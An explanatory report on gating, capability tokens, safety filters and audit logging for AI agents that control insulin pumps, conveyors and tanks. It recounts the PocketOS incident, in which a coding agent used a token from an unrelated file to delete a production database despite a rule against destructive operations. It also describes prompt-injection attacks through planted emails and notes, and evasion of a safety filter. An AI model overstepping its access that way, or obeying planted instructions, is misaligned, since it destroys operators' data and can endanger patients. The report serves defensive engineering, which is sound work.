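# Runtime enforcement and audit logging for AI agents that act on physical systems

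## How an AI agent's decision becomes a physical action

Runtime enforcement means checking what a computer system is about to do and stopping the action if it breaks a rule. Audit logging means recording those actions, and the decisions about them, so that people can reconstruct events later. Both practices are decades old, but they have only recently been applied to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose actions and send them to tools or equipment. Most agents work on files, web pages and databases, but a few have begun to work on physical systems. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote recipes for a machine that deposits thin films. In *DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models dosed insulin for simulated patients.

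Engineers can limit such an agent's actions with controls outside the model. Permissions define which operations the agent may request. Checks compare each request with rules and the equipment's current condition before anything moves. Logs record what the agent proposed, what the check decided and what happened next. The main advantage of these controls is that they do not require the model to behave well. However, they depend on assumptions about the systems around the model, and most of the direct evidence on how they perform with AI agents comes from simulators, prototypes and single laboratories.

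### From proposal to effect

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory assembly station whose conveyor has stopped while the station waits. A planner that runs on a language model decides to restart the conveyor. The model needs about a second to decide, and an operator may then have to confirm the decision. The planner outputs a structured message containing a RESUME command for the conveyor and the planner's two assumptions, that the line is in its running mode and that the gripper is open.

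At this point the action is only a proposal. A component outside the model, called the gate, decides whether to release it. The literature review in *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) allows for five outcomes: the gate may authorize the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or escalate to a person.

A released command travels over the plant's network to a controller, the deterministic device or program that drives the equipment. In a factory this is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and sets outputs in a short repeating cycle called a scan. During a scan, the PLC switches the motor on. The belt moves, sensors register the movement, and software copies the new state of the line to the data store that the planner and the gate read. That copy can lag behind the PLC's own state.

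The gate and the controller work at different speeds. D'Agati and colleagues put the PLC's interlocks (fixed rules that block an action while a dangerous condition holds) at under 50 milliseconds, the gate between milliseconds and seconds, and planning at the scale of minutes. An interlock blocks a dangerous movement no matter where the command came from, while the gate's decision can also depend on who sent the command, under what authority and on what assumptions. The gate does not replace the interlock. D'Agati and colleagues state that their gate does not provide physical safety, and they leave torque limits, collision envelopes and certified stops to the safety-rated layer underneath.

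An insulin pump, which supplies the insulin that people with type 1 diabetes depend on, has the same chain with different parts. A continuous glucose sensor produces a reading every five minutes, and the agent uses recent readings, earlier doses and any reports of meals to propose a dose. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a deterministic layer then checks the proposal against the insulin still active from earlier doses, the rate at which glucose is changing and the patient's own dosing limits. The pump's firmware is the controller and meters out the insulin. In the simulator that Li and colleagues built, a blockage after this point can still leave the patient with less insulin than the agent requested.

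*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent connected to a real laboratory instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. Each request had to pass checks in the agent's own process, in a backend service and in another service beside the instrument. During the first 52 minutes, the software refused twelve requests, at least one because the researcher had not yet turned on agent execution. Later, the agent submitted 13 samples during a period of 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher. It would be unwise to rely on a person to catch a bad command over a period that long.

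### Why physical action is different

Actions taken in software can often be undone. *Kairos* (2026) describes a security monitor for software agents that relies on this. It holds back an action's effect while the agent continues with provisional data, which the system can later discard. This doesn't work when the agent needs the actual result before it can continue, so the monitor must then decide before it sends anything. Nearly all of an agent's actions on a pump or a conveyor seem to be of this kind. With an insulin pump, for example, the next dose depends on how the last one affected the patient's glucose, and insulin cannot be removed once it is in the body, where it keeps acting for hours.

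Delay has a physical cost as well. In an example from Or, who heads the company STATE16, a warehouse robot moves at speed v, takes a time τ to perceive and react, and brakes at rate a. Its stopping distance, with a safety margin m, is

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m.

A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres of clearance to stop, assuming a quarter-second delay, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres. If an obstruction cuts the clearance it can rely on to 0.8 metres, the gate should not release the movement, even if the plan looks sensible. The gate's own checking time also adds to the delay, so a check that took an extra half second would add 0.6 metres to the stopping distance.

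A command can return successfully before the hardware has carried it out, or even if it never does. In the deposition system of Penkov and colleagues, a command returns as soon as the control software accepts it, so the return doesn't show what the hardware did. On one occasion the interface accepted a badly formed command to a power supply, discarded it and logged nothing, so the supply stayed off while the calling program treated it as on. An abort also returned early, because the full shutdown took around 30 seconds. If the connection drops halfway through a command, the caller cannot tell whether the command ran. It has to query the machine before trying again, because a blind retry could, for example, make an insulin pump deliver a dose twice.

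Querying the machine helps only if its sensors are accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* concerns certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that gave readings below the wearer's true glucose. Someone who trusts such a reading may skip or delay insulin. By January 7, 2026, the manufacturer, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. The notice concerns treatment decisions made by people, not AI agents, but an automatic gate using the same false low readings would have refused an insulin dose that the patient needed.

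This is also why refusal is not automatically safe. Leaving a conveyor stopped mostly reduces production, but leaving a drug pump stopped deprives its user of an essential drug.

### The reference monitor

The standard account of what a gate must be like comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs on it. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The proposal already covered devices, so applying it to a pump is a small step.

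Anderson attached three requirements to whatever hardware and software implements the monitor.

- It must always be invoked. If some program is exempt, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements itself.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that its subjects can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody has grounds for claiming that it works in all cases.

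A Honeywell computer of the time failed to check every memory access. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user's behalf. The operating system was not a reliable monitor either, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several attempts to break into it had succeeded.

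A sentence in an agent's prompt such as "Never deliver more than four units of insulin at once" meets none of the requirements. Nothing invokes it, because no separate step between the model's output and the pump compares the dose with the number four; the sentence is one influence on the output among many. It is not tamper-proof, because it sits in the same stream of text as everything else the agent reads. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that hostile text in a web page or document can blur the line between data and instructions and so take over an agent that uses tools. Nor is it small enough to verify, because any enforcement happens inside the model, and if 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, so are billions of parameters. The sentence may well make overdoses rarer, but it only guides the model, whereas a four-unit limit in the gate's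 code is enforced. Penkov and colleagues make the same distinction when they call their agent "bounded by construction rather than by instruction".

Recent work on AI agents has adopted Anderson's requirements largely unchanged. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies them to agent actions and does not claim that doing so is new. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that the sequence of actions the monitor allows satisfies the stated rules, whatever the agent proposes. The proof assumes nothing about the language model's behaviour, but it does assume that the monitor intercepts every relevant effect and interprets each one correctly.

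That burden is considerable in physical installations, because equipment tends to have more than one control route. Liu and colleagues' agent worked under limits that a researcher had approved, including a cap of 20 sample injections. About twenty minutes later, the researcher wanted more. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the new cap of 30 was written directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval procedure. Nobody meant any harm, but the episode showed that limits could be changed without the required check. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies, lists bypasses of safety processes among the significant risks of AI in industrial control.

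Even a perfect reference monitor leaves some problems unsolved. Anderson assumed that the system knows who its users are, that its communications and premises are secure, and that the hardware works. The monitor also enforces whatever policy its owners give it, including a bad one. The concept does not cover what should happen after the monitor refuses an action. For that, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points to runtime assurance, a separate tradition in which a monitor can transfer control from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. An insulin pump needs something like this because someone or something still has to supply the insulin after a refusal.

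### Three threats

How much protection the controls give depends on what has gone wrong. In the simplest case, nobody has interfered with the agent, but it makes a mistake such as miscalculating a dose, confusing units or restarting the wrong conveyor. D'Agati and colleagues designed for this case, assuming that the sources of commands may be faulty but are not malicious.

An agent can also reason correctly from false inputs. These inputs may be wrong by accident, as when a glucose sensor reads low, or someone may have planted them. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The factory equivalent would be a maintenance note with a hidden instruction to restart the line.

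The hardest case is an agent or intruder that attacks the gate itself. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes a malicious user who has legitimate access and uses it to attack the protection mechanism, for example by replacing parts of the operating system or targeting the file that lists authorized users. Against a modern gate, the equivalents would be rewriting its policy, stealing an operator's credentials or finding a path to the controller that bypasses it. Anderson chose the term "malicious user" partly to avoid futile arguments about motive. Likewise, a gate's designer does not have to settle whether a model can intend anything before asking what happens if its outputs attack the gate.

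| Control | Faulty agent | Agent misled by its inputs | Agent or intruder working against the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Confine mistakes to the operations granted, but do not catch a wrong value within them | Limit what a planted instruction can achieve, but leave every granted operation open to misuse | Hold only while the attacker cannot obtain wider rights |
| Checks | Stop whatever breaks a stated rule, but miss errors that no rule describes | Stop inputs that conflict with other evidence, but pass a plausible falsehood | Hold only if every route runs through the gate and the attacker cannot alter it |
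| Logs | Help people find the error afterwards, but stop nothing | Preserve the false input for investigators, but stop nothing | Can expose later changes to entries, but may have no entry for an action that avoided the gate |

Faulty agents get past both permissions and checks because rules about equipment don't determine whether an action suits the task. Penkov and colleagues note that a recipe can be physically valid, pass every check and still produce a poor mirror. Similarly, a dose within the pump's limits can be wrong for the patient at that time.

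Misled agents pose a different problem. According to *Kairos*, whether an action is legitimate often depends on where its inputs came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on what the user wanted, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that must either allow or block each action will therefore make mistakes, blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks. Combining different kinds of check should help. *ConfGuard* (2026) compares monitors that trace where a value came from with its own method, which checks the value against a physical model of the machine, and claims that the two never reject the same call. That is probably too strong, since a planted value can also be physically absurd, and both checks could then reject it. Still, an origin check could stop a believable dose from an untrusted web page, and a physical check could stop an impossible reading from a trusted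 sensor.

There is less evidence about deliberate attacks on the gate. Penkov and colleagues did not test their own safety layer against them, but they describe another team that had a language model write control code for a trapped-ion system, a physics apparatus. That team attacked its own safety filter with 1,932 scripts. The filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts in a control set, but the team found that an attacker could evade its static stage. An attacker who controls the gate can also make it write false log entries. A log that exposes later alterations would not detect these, because the entries were false when written.

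## Narrowing what the agent is permitted to do

The simplest way to keep an agent from taking a dangerous action is not to give it permission. Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder put in its standard form in 1975, each program and user should have only the permissions its job requires. The principle applies to equipment as well as files, and Qi and colleagues include robotic calls among the agent actions that should go through least-privilege permissions. Nobody can list in advance everything a language model may attempt, so its permissions set the outer limit on the damage it can do.

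### An over-broad token

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental companies. The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, which developers keep separate from the live system. It ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed an access token, a string that a service accepts as proof of permission, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. A single request took nine seconds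 to delete the volume and the backups stored inside it.

The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive operations, but the rule did not stop it. Accounts like Crane's, in which an agent running on a leading 2026 model went well beyond its task, are the practical reason for enforcing limits outside the model. Experiments also support doing so. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with carefully crafted malicious instructions. On average, the attacks succeeded 91% of the time against agents that decided step by step and 79% against agents that planned first.

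Railway disputes part of Crane's account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, replying for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment existed. The token in this incident had access to the whole account, and he concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote his post, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay before deletions through the API become final.

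On both accounts, a narrower token of this kind would still have left a gap. Apart from logins for third-party apps, the options Abdelwahab lists limit where a token can act, but not which operations it can perform there. A token limited to PocketOS's production project could have been used to change domains, but it could apparently still have deleted the production volume.

The incident also shows that an agent effectively holds every credential it can read, whether or not anyone meant it to. Even if Crane had given the agent its own narrow token, the other token would still have worked. In the same way, a technician's password in a configuration file could undo the limits on an insulin pump.

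### Capabilities and the narrowing rule

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and what its holder may do with it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the idea in 1966. In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) contrast capabilities with authority that depends on the requester's identity. Their system places a gate between a language-model agent and its tools and issues a short-lived capability for each approved request.

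Capabilities make it possible to pass on part of a right. If a holder with rights R passes them on with a restriction C, the recipient's rights are

R′ = R ∩ C,

the actions that both R and C allow. Suppose an agent may dose the patients on one ward and passes that right on with the restriction "patients 014 and 200", but patient 200 is on another ward. The recipient may dose only patient 014. A restriction can never add a right, however carelessly someone writes it, and this remains true after any number of further steps.

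Capabilities also address the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission gave the billing file as the output destination, and the compiler overwrote it because the system checked the compiler's rights and not the user's. A hospital's dosing service could fail in the same way. Suppose it can command every pump on a ward and an agent responsible for patient 014 sends it a request to dose patient 015. If the pump checks only whether the service may command it, patient 015 receives the dose. If the agent must instead supply a capability for the pump, and the service uses only that capability, the request fails because the agent has none for patient 015's pump.

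A language-model agent is also a deputy, acting for its user, but capabilities help less here. An agent may legitimately hold the right to make payments when a planted transaction record gives an attacker's account as the recipient. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that narrowing the capability is not enough in this case, so their gate tracks where sensitive values came from and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted content. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) protects an earlier step by deriving capabilities only from the user's authenticated request, so text that the model reads or writes can't create or widen one.

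### Macaroons step by step

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The design relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Someone without the key can't feasibly produce a valid code for a new message or work out the key from a code.

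Suppose that a pump's dosing service holds a secret key K. It chooses an identifier, id, for a right to dose, and computes

s₀ = HMAC(K, id).

The token consists of id and s₀. To add a restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat, the holder uses the current code as the key for the next one:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, caveat i).

The narrowed token contains id, the list of caveats and only the newest code. At 14:00, a hospital server that holds the right to dose could narrow it three times for an agent:

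- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "patient = 014")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "dose ≤ 2 units")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 14:15")

The agent receives id, the three caveats and s₃. At 14:05 it requests 1.5 units for patient 014. The service recomputes the chain from K using the caveats in the token, and compares the result with the s₃ it received. It then checks every caveat against the request. If it can't confirm one, perhaps because it doesn't recognize the wording, it refuses the request.

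Suppose the agent tries to remove the time limit by deleting the third caveat. The service will then compute s₂ and check for it in the token. The agent has only s₃, which was produced using s₂ as the secret key, so it cannot work out s₂. Changing "2 units" to "5 units" also fails, because it alters every later code. The agent can validly add a caveat that reads "dose ≤ 5 units", but this has no effect because the two-unit caveat must still hold. Similarly, if a token has several expiry times, the earliest one applies (Madden, 2024).

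*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally analyzes the cryptography, and Birgisson and colleagues report complete security proofs for three versions of the design. The proofs do not cover how people handle the tokens. The hospital server still has the wider tokens, so it must keep s₀, s₁ and s₂ away from the agent. Anyone who copies the agent's token can use it within its caveats. Only a service with K can verify a token, but K would also let its holder remove caveats, so the hospital could not safely give K to an outside auditor.

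A version based on public-key signatures allows outside verification but is slower. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458. The public-key version also needs a new key pair whenever a holder passes on a right, and creating one took 54 milliseconds. These delays would be negligible for a pump that receives a dose command every five minutes.

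Caveats restrict only what they mention, which can be a weakness when a service changes. Birgisson and colleagues describe a read-only storage service that later gains a delete operation. Tokens issued before the change may contain no caveat about operations, so they could then permit deletion. The service can prevent this by refusing the new operation to old tokens or by writing its version number into every token. A pump would need the same precaution whenever new firmware added a remote command.

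### Choosing the limits

| Limit | Example for an insulin pump | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or operation | The agent may request a dose but not change the pump's settings | Any dose size |
| Argument range | No more than 2 units per dose | Repeated doses |
| Time | Only before 14:15 | Anything the other limits allow before then |
| Place | Only patient 014's pump, and only from the ward's network | A bad request from the right place |
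| Cumulative budget | No more than 4 units in total | A badly timed dose within the total |

Limits on which tools an agent may use are the easiest to write. The three-tier key in Penkov and colleagues' deposition system also sorts operations by who may request them. For equipment, limits on the range of argument values usually matter more, because the same command can be harmless at one value and lethal at another.

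Time, place and argument limits are easy to enforce because the service can check each request without remembering earlier ones. For the same reason, they cannot cap the total across requests. The token in the example permits two units each time the agent asks, and one such dose every minute from 14:00 to 14:14 would total 30 units. Preventing this requires a cumulative budget, so the gate must keep a count. If the pump accepts commands from more than one gate, the gates must share that count.

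Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's budgets limit the number of calls an agent can make. Their sample banking policy, for instance, lets an agent send money once, with a token that lasts 30 seconds. A limit on calls restricts the total amount of insulin only if each dose is also limited. For example, two calls of at most two units each allow a total of at most four units.

Adding limits can create conflicts, even when each limit is sensible on its own. AgentCap checks the whole policy for such conflicts before deployment, and in its authors' banking policy it found a capability that no agent could obtain. The equivalent on a pump would be a right to dose that the policy defines but nobody can use.

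### Revocation and its delay

If a nurse withdraws the agent's right to dose at 14:01 and the service checks only the token's expiry time, the token will keep working for another 14 minutes. Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay, but the agent must then obtain new tokens more often and will lose permission sooner if its connection drops.

The service can instead check every request against a list of revoked tokens. It can also delete the stored key from which the token was derived, which takes effect immediately but invalidates every other token derived from that key. With macaroons, a caveat can require fresh proof from another service. The proof is itself a macaroon and may last only seconds, so the other service can revoke access by issuing no more proofs and letting the last one expire. But if that service is unreachable, the agent cannot get a new proof and the pump will refuse the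 doses the agent requests.

AgentCap also revokes rights automatically. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, which AgentCap multiplies by 0.7 after each refused request and each completed call that the surrounding system labels abnormal. The agent loses its right to write data after the second such event, when its score is 0.392, and all its rights after the third, when its score is 0.274. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao varied the settings, complete revocation took between one and ten events. Allowing three events may be reasonable for an office agent, but three abnormal insulin doses could seriously harm a patient before the agent lost all its rights.

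### Delegation between agents

When one agent hands part of its work to another, the second agent needs some of the first one's rights. AgentCap writes the narrowing rule as a set of conditions on the new token. If a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed, then

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d,

where the primes mark the recipient's token. The last condition guarantees that the chain ends. At every call, the gateway checks each signature and each link back to the original token, and refuses the call if anyone has revoked any part of the chain. Agents may exchange messages freely, but a message carries no authority, so one agent cannot simply tell another to exceed its rights.

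The condition on budgets compares each recipient's budget with its parent's but does not, by itself, limit the total across several recipients. An agent with a budget of two doses could pass a budget of two to each of three others, allowing six doses in total. For insulin, all the tokens that descend from one right need to draw on a single count.

### Tests on language-model agents

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that writes permissions for each task. Before the agent has read anything untrusted, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. The gate blocks any call that matches no rule. As the agent works, the model can propose changes to the rules, and a separate solver decides whether each change narrows or widens them. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, the new policy P′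 is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The solver searches for a call that the proposed policy P′ would permit and the current policy P would not. If none exists, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The tasks require reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the new permissions need approval. Once the agent has learned Alice's Slack name, the rules automatically narrow to allow messages only to her. Another email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the model that writes the rules follows this instruction and proposes a change to allow it, the solver identifies the change as a widening, and the approver can refuse it.

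Shi and colleagues tested Progent, mostly with GPT-4o, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents completed legitimate tasks about as often with Progent as without it, with marginal losses for some models.

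Progent's headline results come from runs in which the approver accepted every update that widened the agent's permissions, so they do not measure the protection the approval step is supposed to provide. Most of the benefit came from the starting rules, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any updates. A careful human approver reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the updates needed approval, so the human's workload was small. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results may cause updates to loosen them. The solver addresses the second objection only if someone is willing to refuse those updates.

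Simpler permissions may have much of the same effect. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed AgentDojo's logs for a defence in which a model chooses the permitted tools before the agent starts but does not limit their arguments. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agents completed 69.7% of their legitimate tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. However, Shi and colleagues found that the same kind of filter reduced task success more than Progent did, so it remains unclear how much finer limits affect task success.

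Newer systems have had similarly strong results. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that AgentCap reduced attack success for both models they tested, and that no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on the AgentDojo or InjecAgent benchmarks. They ran each condition once, so it is unclear how much the results might vary. In Li and colleagues' tests, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, while task success fell by at most three percentage points. However, the version they tested could restore some calls after blocking them, and they proved their security guarantee for a stricter version.

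All these benchmarks consist of software tasks. Their measure of lost task success also transfers poorly to physical equipment, where wrongly blocking a call can do more harm than leaving an email unsent.

### Permitted but wrong

Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several legitimate ones. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, which steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel, from the 1.0% figure.

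An agent can also make an honest mistake without exceeding its permissions. The token for patient 014 allows a two-unit dose at 14:05 whether the patient's glucose is high and rising or dangerously low. Lowering the limit to one unit would make a mistaken dose smaller, but it would also give too little insulin when the patient needs two units. The gate has to check the patient's current condition before releasing the dose to distinguish these situations.

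## Checking each action before it is released

Or calls each decision to release or withhold an action an authorization event. The gate receives the proposed action a, an estimate s of the current physical state, the limits C that apply, and evidence e about the quality of the estimate, such as the age of a sensor reading. It returns one of the five answers introduced earlier:

G(a, s, C, e) ∈ {authorize, modify, block, fallback, escalate}.

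Many rules also depend on what has already happened, such as how much insulin a patient has received, so the gate needs a record of earlier actions.

The agent's confidence in its proposal cannot replace any of these inputs. A robot with an outdated map may be very confident about a route that is now blocked, because both the confidence and the route come from that map. In Or's terminology, a "silent failure" occurs when the gate authorizes an action even though the true state rules it out or the evidence was insufficient. Nothing crashes, because every component is still running normally.

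### Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate cannot enforce some sensible rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a program one step at a time and stop it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has information about the program's past steps and its next step, but not about what it will do later. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad event must never occur. A run breaks such a rule at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it.

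Schneider represents these rules as security automata. An automaton has states and permitted transitions between them. Before each step of the program, the monitor looks for a matching transition from the current state and stops the program if there is none.

Suppose that after an emergency stop, a conveyor must not restart until an operator has reset the line. The automaton needs two states, ready and locked. An emergency stop moves it to locked, and a reset moves it back to ready. The RESUME command has a transition only from ready, so the gate rejects any RESUME that arrives while the line is locked. The gate cannot prevent an emergency stop, but it can still enforce the rule because it controls RESUME, the only step that would break it.

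Now suppose that the conveyor must restart within 30 seconds of the reset. If the agent sends nothing, the gate has no command to refuse and the deadline passes. This rule is also a safety property, since a run breaks it at a definite moment, but the gate cannot enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by distinguishing events that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation results from an event that it can prevent.

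This matters for physical equipment because the gate can observe most of what people care about but cannot directly control it. A belt coasts after its motor stops, and a tank keeps filling while its valve closes. So the gate cannot directly enforce a rule such as "The level must never exceed 10 metres." It can only enforce a rule about commands, which engineers must choose so that the level stays within that limit. Whether the rule achieves this depends on how accurate their model of the tank is.

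A monitor that can also suppress or insert steps can enforce more rules than one that can only stop a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) calls such monitors edit automata and proves that they can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose an agent that opens a tank's inlet must also open its vent, in either order. If the inlet command comes first, a monitor that can only stop the program has to reject it, even though the vent command may come next. An edit automaton can hold the inlet command and release both commands once the vent command arrives. This works only if the agent does not need to see the inlet open before it sends the vent command.

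An edit automaton could also insert a RESUME command just before the conveyor's 30 seconds run out. This would ensure the command is sent on time, but the belt might still not move, because the motor may have failed. The gate would also be starting a movement that no agent or operator requested, so it would first have to check that the gripper was open.

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it does not change the effect of a run that already obeyed the rule. A gate that blocks everything is sound but useless, because it also blocks runs that obey the rule.

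Gates often give up some transparency because they cannot enforce the exact rule people want. One such rule is "Text planted in a maintenance note must not influence the agent's commands." To detect any influence, the monitor would have to compare the run with what the agent would have done without the note, but it observes only one run. Schneider points out that monitors handle rules of this kind by enforcing a stricter one. AgentCap's check on payment recipients is an example, and it will sometimes block a payment that the user wanted.

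### Shields and safety filters

A gate that checks only an action's immediate effect can intervene too late. A robot that enters a narrow aisle too fast may break no rule at the entrance, yet be unable to stop before it reaches the far wall. A shield also accounts for what can happen after the action. Engineers give a program a model of the environment and a formal rule, and the program works out in advance, for every state, which actions still leave a way to obey the rule. The shield blocks or replaces any other action the agent proposes.

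Checking an action before it is released requires a model of how dangerous situations arise. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no such model is available for the environments in which language-model agents work. This objection is fair for a household robot but less convincing for a tank or a conveyor, whose behaviour engineers can often describe with a few equations.

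A safety filter is a gate that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. If A_safe is the set of actions that satisfy every limit in the current state, the filter releases

ã = Π(a), the member of A_safe closest to a.

Mathematicians call this a projection onto the safe set. A safe command is its own nearest safe command, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

The filter still needs a way to decide which commands are safe. One method uses a barrier function h, which is positive while there is room to spare and reaches zero at the limit. The filter allows a command only if

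dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes under that command. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. The condition therefore lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small. At the limit itself, the margin may not shrink at all.

Suppose a tank has a limit of 10 metres and a current level of 9 metres. Its area is 2 square metres, and 0.01 cubic metres flow out each second. The designer chooses α(h) = 0.01h per second, and the agent requests an inflow of 0.05 cubic metres per second. If q is the inflow, the calculation is as follows:

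- The margin is h = 10 − 9 = 1 metre.
- The level rises at (q − 0.01)/2 metres per second, so dh/dt = −(q − 0.01)/2.
- The condition becomes −(q − 0.01)/2 + 0.01 × 1 ≥ 0.
- Solving for q gives q ≤ 0.03 cubic metres per second.

The filter reduces the requested inflow from 0.05 to 0.03. At the requested rate, the tank would have reached its limit in 50 seconds. The permitted inflow falls as the tank fills, to 0.02 at 9.5 metres and 0.01 at 10 metres, where it equals the outflow and the level stops rising.

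These numbers depend on choices that the designer must justify. With α(h) = 0.02h, the filter would have allowed the full 0.05, because the larger coefficient lets the level approach the limit faster. The filter must also recalculate often enough. If it set the inflow to 0.03 and didn't recalculate for two minutes, the level would rise by 1.2 metres and pass the limit.

The nearest safe command is not always a sensible one. Suppose two pipes feed the tank and the agent requests 0.04 of one ingredient and 0.01 of another, a ratio of four to one, but the total must fall to 0.03. If the filter uses ordinary geometric distance, it subtracts 0.01 from each flow, leaving 0.03 of the first ingredient and none of the second. This prevents an overflow but ruins the mixture. The filter would need the ratio as an additional limit to release 0.024 and 0.006 instead.

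Filters also need the agent's request in a form they can calculate with. A language model may produce a plan such as "top up the tank before the night shift", which other software must turn into a flow rate before the filter can work. Or regards this mismatch as the main obstacle to using barrier functions with such models, rather than any weakness in the mathematics.

### When the state is uncertain

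The calculation for the tank took the level and the outflow as exact, but sensors have errors. A cautious gate considers every state that is consistent with its readings and allows an action only if the limits hold in all of them. Write each limit k as a function cₖ(a, s) that is zero or negative when action a satisfies the limit in state s. If U is the set of possible states, the gate requires

max over s in U, and over all k, of cₖ(a, s) ≤ 0.

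Suppose the tank's level sensor may be wrong by 0.2 metres and the outflow may be as low as 0.005 cubic metres per second. In the worst case, the margin is 0.8 metres and the tank drains at half the expected rate. The largest permitted inflow is then 0.005 + 2 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.021 cubic metres per second, compared with 0.03 before. If the sensor could be wrong by a whole metre, the tank might already be full, so the gate would allow only 0.005. More accurate sensors therefore let the gate allow more under the same limits.

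The same reasoning applies to distances for Or's warehouse robot, which needs 0.95 metres to stop. Suppose its map shows 1.1 metres of free space, but a pallet blocks the sensors' view and the error could be 0.3 metres, leaving as little as 0.8 metres. A gate that used the map's figure would release the movement, while one that allowed for the error would block it or reduce the speed. By the same stopping formula, the robot can stop within 0.8 metres at about 1.04 metres per second.

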